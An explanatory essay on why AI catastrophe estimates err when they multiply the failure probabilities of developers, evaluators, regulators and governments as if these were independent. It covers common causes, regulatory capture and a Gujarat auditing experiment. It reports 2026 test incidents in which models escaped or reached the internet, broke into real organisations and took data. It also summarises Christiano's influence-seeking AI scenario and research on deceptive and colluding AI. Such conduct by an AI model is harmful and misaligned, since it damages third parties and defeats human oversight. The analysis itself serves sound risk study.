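# Correlated institutional failures in estimates of AI catastrophe

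## Independence, conditional probability and the chance that every safeguard fails

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of a civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) names three extreme cases: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the long-term future. None of these has happened, so nobody can estimate their probability from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. People who estimate the probability of a catastrophe usually break the event into parts, give each part a probability and combine those probabilities.

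One way to break down the estimate is to ask who could stop the catastrophe. The company that built the dangerous system could decide not to release it. Outside evaluators, who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, could raise the alarm. A regulator could forbid the release or order a recall, and if all of these failed, a government could still use emergency powers. Each of these is an institutional safeguard, meaning an organisation or procedure that could stop a given AI catastrophe. Joint failure is the event that every safeguard on the list fails in the same scenario.

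The argument at issue is that a catastrophe requires joint failure, because a single working safeguard would prevent it. Each safeguard, taken alone, is fairly unlikely to fail, since the people in it are mostly competent and don't want a catastrophe. On this argument, the chance of joint failure is tiny because it is the product of several fairly small numbers.

Sienicki and Sienicki come close to the opening premise when they hold that a catastrophe requires both a mechanism for very large harm and an inadequate response from the safeguards. They discuss barriers that might interrupt the process, including evaluation, containment, governance and emergency intervention, but they don't multiply probabilities and decline to put a number on extinction. They also say that weak governance may increase exposure along several pathways at once, which is a problem for anyone who wants to multiply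 failure probabilities as if they were independent.

### When multiplying is allowed

A safeguard's separate failure probability (which statisticians call the marginal probability) is the chance that it fails, averaged over everything the estimator does not know about the other safeguards. Its conditional failure probability is the chance that it fails given that certain others have failed. A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains conditional probability as a fraction. For example, the probability that the evaluator fails given that the developer fails is the share of the developer's failure probability that comes from cases in which both fail.

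The rule for combining conditional probabilities is the chain rule, which Tian (2022), in *Lecture 6*, gives for three events as

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives P(A and B). Multiplying that by P(C given A and B) gives P(A and B and C). These steps don't depend on how A, B and C are related, so the formula is always valid, whether the events are tightly linked or unrelated, and the events can go in any order.

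Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that learning whether some safeguards failed does not change the failure probability of the rest. Under independence, P(B given A) equals P(B) and P(C given A and B) equals P(C), so the chain rule reduces to P(A) × P(B) × P(C). Without independence, that product is correct only by numerical coincidence.

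Suppose there are four safeguards: the developer's release decision, an outside evaluator, a regulator, and government emergency action. Considered separately, each has a 0.2 probability of failing. This figure is illustrative; nobody has measured it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or one in 625.

The 0.2 can be read as the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed. Sakharov (2026) defines a barrier's failure probability this way in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider. He then multiplies the barriers' failure probabilities by the chance that the accident would have happened without them. On this reading, 0.0016 is the chance that all four safeguards fail once a dangerous system exists and somebody has to stop it. If such a situation had a one in ten chance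 of arising, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.00016.

Two safeguards are enough to show how the product goes wrong. If the developer and the evaluator are independent, both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Now suppose the evaluator fails in 60% of the cases in which the developer does. The chain rule gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, three times as much. Spread over 1,000 imagined scenarios, the linked case looks like this:

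| | Evaluator fails | Evaluator works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fails | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Developer works | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The evaluator still fails in 200 scenarios out of 1,000, so its separate failure probability is still 0.2, and a study of evaluators alone would find nothing wrong. But most of its failures now happen when the developer has also failed, which is when they do the damage. When the developer makes the right decision, the evaluator fails only one time in ten.

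This is positive dependence, in which one failure makes another more likely. Under negative dependence, one failure makes another less likely, so multiplying the separate probabilities overestimates the chance that both happen. In the extreme case, two safeguards never fail together, and people sometimes mistake this separation for independence. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecturer warns against this confusion and calls two mutually exclusive events "as dependent as Siamese twins", since learning that one happened tells you that the other did not.

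Checking the safeguards two at a time doesn't establish independence either. The slides for the same course, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 3* (2010), give a counterexample with two fair coin tosses. Let A be "the first toss is heads", B "the second toss is heads" and C "both tosses give the same result". Each event has probability 1/2, and any two of them are independent. But if A and B both happen, C must happen too, so the probability of all three is 1/4, twice the 1/8 you get by multiplying their probabilities. An estimator who finds no link between any two institutions therefore still isn't justified in multiplying all four probabilities.

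An estimate can apply the chain rule correctly and still use badly chosen probabilities. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity is destroyed only if four layers of protection all fail. AI might hit a technical ceiling, humanity might ban the research, the goals of powerful AI might turn out harmless (alignment), or people might detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). The model uses the chain rule correctly, making each layer's failure conditional on the failure of the earlier ones. A person with no idea about any layer might give each failure a probability of 0.5 and get a 6.25% chance that humanity is destroyed.

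Grossi accepts the formula but objects to the last 0.5, the chance that oversight fails. People will probably oversee powerful AI with the help of other AI, which works only if that other AI is aligned. If half of oversight's chance of success depends on aligned AI, that half is lost once alignment has failed, so the chance that oversight fails rises to 0.75 and the total rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. His split into equal halves is arbitrary, and he notes that the principle behind it is controversial. Still, the mistake he describes is easy to make. The formula requires the probability that oversight fails given that alignment has already failed, but the estimator uses the probability that it fails in general. This mistake is part of what critics of long multiplied estimates call the multiple-stage fallacy.

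### Where dependence comes from

If a restaurant's fire exit is locked, the town's building inspector, the fire service and the insurer's surveyor each have a chance to notice. Their failures to notice can be linked in three ways.

One is a common cause, a single condition that raises the failure probability of several safeguards at once. When the town cuts the budget that funds both the building office and the fire service, both start skipping visits, though neither has affected the other. Engineers often worry about common causes. Sakharov calls independence a "strong" assumption and points out that two barriers installed as backups for each other may share a sensor, power supply, software or maintenance procedure, so one disturbance could disable both.

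One safeguard's failure can also directly cause another's. The surveyor sees a fire certificate on the wall and doesn't check the back corridor, so the fire service's mistake leads to the surveyor's without any outside condition being involved. Grossi gives the example of castaways on a desert island whom either of two boat companies might rescue. If each company has an even chance of coming, treating them as independent gives a 0.25 chance of no rescue. But suppose the second company sends a boat only if it picks up the SOS signal or hears the news from the first company's boat. If the first company doesn't come, the second has one less way to learn of the castaways, so the chance of no rescue is higher than 0.25. Influence can also make joint failure less likely. A surveyor who has heard that the fire service botched its last inspection may well look harder.

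The third source of dependence is the estimator's own ignorance. Suppose a family moves to the town knowing nothing about its officials, and learns that the building inspector approved the locked exit. Even if there was no budget cut and the offices never talk to each other, the family should think worse of the fire service, because the inspector's lapse is evidence that this may be a town where people don't take inspections very seriously.

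Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with two biased coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and keeps tossing it. Before any toss, the chance of heads on the eleventh toss is 0.5. After ten heads in a row it is very nearly 0.9, because the coin is almost certainly the one biased towards heads. The tosses don't affect each other, but they are independent only for someone who knows which coin it is. For anyone else, the chance of two heads in two tosses is the average of 0.81 for one coin and 0.01 for the other, which is 0.41, rather than the 0.25 that multiplying the separate chances would give.

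Whether failures are independent depends partly on what the estimator knows. A failure probability of 0.2 might mean that a regulator is well understood and fails one time in five, or that regulators are either good at handling AI or hopeless at it, and there seems to be about a one in five chance that they are hopeless. In the second case, multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities understates the chance that they all fail, because learning that one institution is hopeless should raise the estimated chance that the others are too. Giving the regulator its own staff, budget and building doesn't remove this kind of dependence, because an outsider will still be unsure how well institutions of any sort cope with a technology this new.

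### The Swiss cheese model and defence in depth

Defence in depth is safety engineers' term for stacking several protections so that safety survives if some of them fail. The best-known picture of it is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Wreathall brought the idea of defence in depth from the nuclear industry, and Rob Lee later contributed the comparison to Swiss cheese.

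*Human error* (Reason, 2000) gives the famous version of the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of defence is a slice with many holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

In Reason's account of the Swiss cheese model, the holes have causes. Some are active failures, the slips and violations of people on the spot. Others come from latent conditions, which are consequences of earlier decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years. Reason's examples include time pressure and understaffing, and either could open holes in several slices at once. Active failures can also affect more than one slice. At Chernobyl, he notes, the operators switched off one safety system after another. He writes that "far from being random, mishaps tend to fall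 into recurrent patterns". Some specialists do treat the holes as random. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, says that they open and close at random and that harm follows when they happen to align. If chance were the only factor, multiplying the slices' separate probabilities of failure would be the right way to work out the odds that all of them fail.

Part of the problem may be how the Swiss cheese model is drawn. Perneger observes that earlier versions showed the causal pathways behind the failures, but the 2000 version omitted them. He also surveyed 85 people who said they knew the model well, most of them working in health-care quality and safety, and they disagreed widely about what its parts stood for. They were volunteers, so the survey is weak evidence about the profession at large. Their disagreement is still a reason for caution when someone cites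 the model to support a very small probability.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safeguard that fails with probability 0.01 to ten worse ones that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten are independent, the probability that they all fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, that probability is 0.1. The ten then give no more protection than any one of them, and are ten times as likely to fail as the single better safeguard.

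Their paper covers techniques for training AI systems to behave as intended, not institutions. They tentatively judged that the methods that are cheapest to adopt share almost all of their weaknesses, largely because these methods rely on the same training process. The same arithmetic applies to institutions. For the four safeguards with a failure probability of 0.2 each, the chance that all four fail is 0.0016 if they are independent and 0.2, or 125 times as much, if they are perfectly correlated. Reliability engineers have methods for calculating the cases in between, but an estimator can't tell which case applies from the four separate probabilities, and has to find out what the developer, the evaluator, the regulator and the government have in common.

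## Listing the safeguards and finding what they share

The list of safeguards depends on what they would have to stop, and "an AI catastrophe" is too broad a description. A regulator that could keep a dangerous model off the market may be powerless if a foreign army steals it, so a single failure probability for the regulator would average over two different tasks. It is safer to list the safeguards for one scenario at a time and combine the scenarios at the end.

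Suppose a developer releases a model that can carry out cyberattacks without human help. Criminals get hold of it, and within six months they cripple power grids and payment systems in so many countries that repair crews can't keep up and civilisation collapses. The time span is those six months plus the weeks of testing before release. The list includes only safeguards that could act before the point of no return, which is the last moment at which anybody could still prevent the collapse. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the file of numbers needed to run it), copies spread within hours and can't be recovered, so a recall order from the regulator would not help. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, somebody can still switch it off months after release, so the regulator and the government both have a real chance of preventing the collapse.

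For a model under test in late 2026, many of the safeguards on the list can be named. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta make their own release decisions. Outside evaluators include METR, an independent organisation; the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government; and Irregular, a Tel Aviv startup with about 45 employees. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes Irregular as part of a new group of firms that test models before release. Regulators' powers differ between countries, so the estimator has to look up whether any regulator could forbid this release. The last entry is governments with emergency powers. Even this short list can overlap, since a British estimator who lists the UK AI Security Institute as the evaluator and the British government as the emergency responder has counted the same government twice.

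### What counts as failure

A safeguard fails in a scenario if it has not stopped the catastrophe by the point of no return. It can fail in several ways, each with different causes, so it helps to write down which one is meant.

| Way of failing | Meaning | Example in the cyberattack scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The safeguard doesn't exist or has no power over this model | No law lets the regulator block a release |
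| Blind | It could act but doesn't know that it should | The evaluator's tests miss the model's hacking ability |
| Too late | It acts after the point of no return | A recall order arrives when copies have already spread |
| Overruled | Somebody with more authority stops it from acting | The chief executive releases the model over the safety team's objections |
| Ineffective | It acts in time and the action doesn't work | The government orders a shutdown, but copies abroad keep running |

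The developer's release decision fails if the model is released in a form that makes the scenario possible. The regulator fails if it doesn't issue a binding order that keeps the model off the market or gets it withdrawn in time. The government fails if its emergency action doesn't stop the attacks in time.

Failure is harder to define for the evaluator. It can discover that a model is dangerous and tell the developer, but it usually can't stop a release by itself. If "the evaluator fails" means that it gives no warning, then a catastrophe can happen even though the evaluator worked, so its failure probability doesn't belong in the product. If it means that the evaluator didn't get anyone to stop the model, then the evaluator has failed whenever the developer, the regulator and the government have all failed, so its conditional failure probability given those failures is 1. Either way, only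 three of the four safeguards in the earlier example reduce the chance of joint failure. That chance rises from 0.0016 to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, five times as much, even without a common cause.

An evaluator counts as a fourth safeguard only if it has some power of its own, for instance because the developer has bound itself not to release a model without the evaluator's approval. From here on, the four-safeguard example assumes an evaluator with that power.

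### When two safeguards are really one

The evaluator without a veto is an example of a problem Grossi raises about layered models in general. One layer may exist only if another does, so an estimator may count four layers where there are only two. He contrasts this with Covid, when governments closed borders and isolated arrivals, households kept sick members apart and limited shopping trips, and individuals washed their hands and wore masks. These six measures form three blocks that work independently, because closing the border has no effect on whether people wash their hands.

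A simple test is to remove one safeguard from the list and ask what another could still do without it. If the other could do nothing, the two are one safeguard. If it could do less than before, they are two linked safeguards. If it could do just as much, they may still share a weakness that appears only under stress. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from 1961, when an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them, which had four safety mechanisms, began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch.

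Shared suppliers are easy to miss because outsiders seldom know who they are. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers found that their models had attacked real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from Irregular's test environment, or while interacting with it, and broken into three organisations. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online, so the models reached the internet without escaping, although Anthropic had told them they had no access. When the models came across real systems, they mostly assumed these were part of the exercise.

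In the incident that Anthropic considers the most serious, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. Claude couldn't reach the simulated company, found the real one and took several hundred rows of data from its database. OpenAI had the same problem. Its post, quoted in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026), blames a misconfigured Irregular environment and a fictional target whose name matched a real domain. Meta also confirmed that Irregular was involved in its case. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the firm called the three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether any other client was affected. By 19 September, Google had joined the list of affected developers. *One vendor, four AI labs, one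 issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Irregular had told all four developers in late July.

Two other incidents from that summer don't belong with these. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test and get into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this before the Irregular cases came to light. In the other incident, which happened during the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, the testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

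An estimator who had entered one outside evaluator for each of the four developers would have counted four evaluators, but by Irregular's account there was only one, with a single fault. Irregular has an interest in describing the cases as a single mistake, and that description may be too simple. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios that shared an open internet connection. The incidents are also weak evidence about catastrophe, because they were failures to contain a test rather than failures to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, and by Irregular's count they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

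Still, one fault got past several protections at once. The earliest incidents date from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until July, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Claude got into one victim, a security company, through its malware scanner, which installed a malicious software package that Claude had published. Few people would list PyPI, the public registry that hosted the package, as an AI safeguard, but it was the protection that worked. It removed the package automatically after about an hour.

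An estimator could add a line for "anything else that might help", but Grossi points out that nobody knows how many such protections exist or how they relate to the listed ones. Any number for that line is therefore a guess, and a reassuring total shouldn't depend heavily on it.

### AI tools as a shared component

Organisations with no contractor in common may still depend on the same software. Irregular explains that people who oversee AI systems need better tools because one round of testing involves thousands of simulations, too many to check by hand. Ordinary monitoring software is little help because it flags hacking as suspicious, and the models have been told to hack. An obvious solution is to buy an AI model that can read every log and interpret it in context. If the developer, the evaluator and the regulator all buy the same model, an attack that it misses gets past all of them.

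Emergency response can depend on AI in the same way. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports that after the July attack, Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai to analyse the break-in and repair its systems because it couldn't rely on an American model. Here the attacking models and the defending model came from different companies in different countries. A government would be worse off if it could get its tools only from the company whose model was out of control.

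In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes a more extreme form of this dependence. He supposes that training produces some AI systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as doing so gains them more of it. The defences against them, which he calls immune systems, work only while the defenders understand something that the influence-seekers don't. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the defences have to be automated too, and the same training pressures could make them seek influence. Eventually the world could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together.

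Christiano expects such a failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave in response to the shock and make it worse. Conditions then move further from those the other systems were trained for, so more of them fail, and frightened people make mistakes too. He also describes a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and find that no person or system carries it out. Their response may run into the same problem. Government emergency action could therefore fail for the same reason the monitoring failed.

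One objection is that even a very large failure of this kind need not be existential. Some communities live with hardly any modern technology, farming and transport could fall back on older methods, and societies have recovered from deep collapses before. AI systems with different owners and goals, deployed years apart, would also tend to fail at different times, leaving time for lawsuits and new rules after the early failures. Defenders of Christiano's picture answer that once people had lost the power to object, they could die out without any system aiming at it, as many animal species have.

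The question of how permanent the damage would be belongs to the choice of scenario. The important claim for the dependence between safeguards is that different systems fail at different times. That seems reasonable if there are many unrelated AI systems, but it is much less convincing if the institutions on the list all get their monitoring from a handful of developers, because different owners could then be running the same model. Even models from different developers may make the same mistakes, and researchers have begun to measure this overlap.

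### Guards who count on other guards

Safeguards can also weaken one another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure. An added guard might cause the rest of the system to fail, for example by secretly working for the enemy, which is a form of common-mode error. People who feel better protected might take bigger risks, which Sagan called overcompensation. Each guard might also relax because there are others, which he called social shirking. Spare pumps don't do this, but people, as Institutional Investor notes in a summary of Sagan's argument, are aware of each other.

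Shirking can cancel or even reverse the benefit of adding guards. In an invented example, a guard working alone fails with probability 0.2. When a second guard is added, both relax, and each fails with probability 0.4. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.16, which is only slightly better than having one guard. If each fails with probability 0.5 instead, both fail with probability 0.25, which is worse than having one guard. With four guards, the break-even point is a failure probability of about 0.67 each, since 0.67⁴ is roughly 0.2.

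Shirking of this sort raises the separate failure probabilities, so an estimator shouldn't apply a figure from when the evaluator worked alone to an evaluator backed by a regulator. Shirking can also raise the conditional probabilities, as when a regulator looks less closely at models the evaluator has passed, like the surveyor who trusted the fire certificate. Correcting the separate probabilities won't account for this.

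Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode error could make the system less secure as it grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, but overcompensation did not make extra guards backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and Sagan argues only that extra guards can backfire, not that they usually do. Anthropic writes that both companies in the Irregular incidents could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, but an outsider can't tell whether either would have been more careful without the other.

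### Putting the links in a matrix

A matrix helps the estimator keep track of several safeguards and the possible links between them. Each safeguard gets a row, and each condition that might defeat a safeguard gets a column. The estimator marks every cell where the condition could make the safeguard fail. A condition with marks in several rows is a possible common cause of failure.

Dung and Mai listed seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and looked for what they share. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and RLAIF uses ratings from another AI. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed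 system that explains and predicts but has no goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work then trains a stronger one.

The columns are conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety.
- Leaps: AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Deception: models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
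- Collusion: AI systems work together against their overseers.
- Spillover: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally.
- Checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- New situations: good behaviour learned in training does not carry over safely.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable, and a question mark means that they find it unclear.

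| Technique | Cost | Leaps | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
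| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three cheap techniques at the top share five of the seven weaknesses, and the second and third rows are identical. Scientist AI shares no definite weakness with the cheap techniques, but it is expensive. Debate and representation engineering overlap only in the last column, so Dung and Mai want more research on combining them.

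The marks are the judgement of two people, who call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A "yes" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Nobody has measured how often the condition arises or how often the technique then fails, so the table can't provide a correlation. The paper's text also contradicts the table in places. For example, the table rates iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. It would help to have a second person fill in such a matrix separately and then compare the two.

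The same method works for institutions. The columns below are four conditions that could plausibly affect several safeguards. Regulatory capture means that a regulator or auditor has come to favour the interests of the firms it oversees over the public interest. Information asymmetry means that a firm knows things about its systems that its overseers need to know but don't. Time pressure means that a safeguard has too little time to act well. Shared suppliers are contractors or AI tools that more than one safeguard relies on. The entries are a starting point for an estimator to check against their scenario.

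| Safeguard | Regulatory capture | Information asymmetry | Time pressure | Shared suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's release decision | No: the developer is the overseen firm | Little: it knows its own model best, though not completely | Yes: rivals may release first | Yes: outside test environments, AI monitoring tools |
| Outside evaluator | Yes: the developer may be its customer | Yes: the developer decides what it sees | Yes: testing may last only days | Yes: one contractor may serve several developers |
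| Regulator | Yes: it may depend on the industry for staff and advice | Yes: it may rely on the developer's reports | Yes: an order may take longer than a release | Yes, if it uses the same evaluator or AI tools |
| Government emergency action | Possibly: it may take advice from the same firms | Yes: it may need the developer to explain the danger | Yes: it may have hours | Yes, if its response runs on the same AI tools |

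Some of these entries already have evidence. Irregular says its evaluations typically take 48 to 72 hours, which supports the evaluator's entry for time pressure. It also says it timed its report on the incidents to follow its customers' own statements, which shows deference to customers but falls well short of capture. Other entries are only plausible, and an estimator should mark them as such, because a full matrix looks like a finding even when most of it is conjecture.

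The matrix also leaves out direct influence, so it needs a separate list of which safeguards rely on another's work. If the regulator reads the evaluator's report instead of running its own tests, that belongs on the list even if the two have no marked column in common. The same link can appear in several places. For example, a regulator that trusts a faulty report from the developer's own contractor might get marks for information asymmetry and shared suppliers, as well as an entry on the list. The estimator should raise the regulator's conditional failure probability only once for that link, since all three entries describe the same faulty report.

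## Checking for regulatory capture

In the matrix of institutions, regulatory capture is marked "yes" for the outside evaluator and the regulator, and "possibly" for the government. Those marks are based mostly on plausibility. People allege capture far more often than they prove it, so an estimator has to decide how to treat a suspicion.

Suppose the developer in the cyberattack scenario has convinced itself that its model is safe. The evaluator hopes the developer will hire it again next year. The regulator has few specialists of its own and asks the developer's engineers to explain the risks. The legislature has listened to the developer's lobbyists and given the regulator only weak powers to block a release. Each institution has become more likely to act as the developer would like, even though nobody has taken a bribe.

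Regulatory capture does little harm if the developer is right about its model. It mainly raises the other institutions' conditional failure probabilities, because they are likely to be wrong when the developer is wrong.

Capture has limits as an explanation, because developers don't want a catastrophe either. A company that knew its model would bring down the world's power grids would be unlikely to lobby for permission to release it. Capture matters when the developer is mistaken about the danger or accepts a risk the public would refuse.

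### How one interest reaches several safeguards

Payment is the most direct channel for capture. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset that developer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

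Capture can also occur through career moves between regulators and industry, often called the revolving door. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, mention an American telecommunications regulator that made a series of decisions the industry liked. Just over a year later, a commissioner who had cast a pivotal vote left to become a vice-president at one of the regulated companies. They consider capture plausible in this case, but not proven.

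Lobbying can weaken a regulator before it makes any decisions. Carpenter and Moss note that once a law favours an industry, it is very hard for anyone else to steer the agency back towards the public interest. A successful campaign could leave the regulator without the power to stop a release and the government without the power to order a shutdown. Firms can also threaten lawsuits or political attacks, and a regulator that wants to act may hold back if it expects them.

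Regulatory capture can happen without any pressure from industry when policymakers depend on its expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and turn to people who have it, many of whom work for the dominant technology companies. It also describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, the companies know more than the regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

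The last channel is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials who deal with an industry for years may start to think like the people in it, perhaps without noticing, until they can't easily imagine another approach.

The channels reach different institutions, so closing one may leave the others open. For example, paying evaluators from public funds would not limit lobbying. The joint probability of failure is highest when one company, or a few with the same interest, uses several channels at once.

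### What would prove it

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture too readily. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence that industry captured even the earliest national regulators. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, and doesn't show what the commission later did.

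In their definition, capture directs regulation repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who claims that it has happened should therefore:

- say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that somebody could show the account to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
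- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

This is a demanding standard. The American case they think comes closest to meeting it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market, and even there they find the industry's part hard to prove. They accept that their standard may miss some real capture, but they consider the opposite mistake, seeing capture where there is none, much more common.

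They also separate kinds of capture that affect safety differently. In the older theory, firms obtain regulation to keep competitors out. If AI developers did this, consumers might pay more, but the rules might still stop a dangerous release. Corrosive capture, as Carpenter and Moss call it, makes rules or their enforcement weaker than the public interest requires, and this is the kind that makes a safeguard more likely to fail. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without any, and strong if the public would be better off with the regulation scrapped or completely replaced. A weakly captured regulator might be lenient about small violations and still stop a model that was obviously dangerous.

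A lack of proof doesn't make the probability of capture zero. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a one in four chance that the industry has captured both the evaluator and the regulator. If it has, each fails with probability 0.5. If not, each fails with probability 0.1. Suppose also that their failures are otherwise independent. Each one's overall probability of failure is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2, but the probability that both fail is 0.25 × 0.5² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.07, rather than the 0.04 that full independence would give. Accounting for unproven capture can therefore nearly double the estimated probability that both fail.

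Intent also matters less for an estimate than for an accusation. An evaluator that is lenient with a client unprompted has failed as badly as one that the client pressured. Carpenter and Moss would not call the first case capture, but an estimator who uses their definition should still record the link.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest experiment on auditor payment comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. A 1996 scheme required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private firm to measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The scheme had safeguards on paper: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

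The audit system still worked badly. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of the work. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for two years. They randomly put about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions under new rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, whom the researchers paid from a central fund at a flat rate high enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate auditors also earned more. The other plants kept choosing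 and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers back-checked some of these plants too, without warning the auditors that they might.

In the usual reports, auditors put 7% of plants over the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the back-checks put 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. Under the new rules, that gap shrank by about 80%.

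These results give a rough conditional failure probability. Under the usual arrangement, about 44% of the back-checked readings exceeded the limit. If nearly all the false reports favoured the plants, auditors passed about two-thirds of violations as compliant. Under the new rules, they passed about one in seven.

The honesty of particular auditors doesn't explain the difference. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones.

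Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly those furthest above it. Those plants were also the most likely to face severe action, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above it.

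Because the plant paid the auditor, the auditor filed false reports, and those reports kept a willing regulator from punishing the worst offenders. This one arrangement caused two of the safeguards to fail together, and changing it seems to have strengthened both.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. They think the changes depended on each other. Without back-checks, for instance, auditors would probably have kept the extra money instead of spending it on better audits. An AI reform that only changed who pays the evaluator might therefore achieve much less than the reform in Gujarat. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

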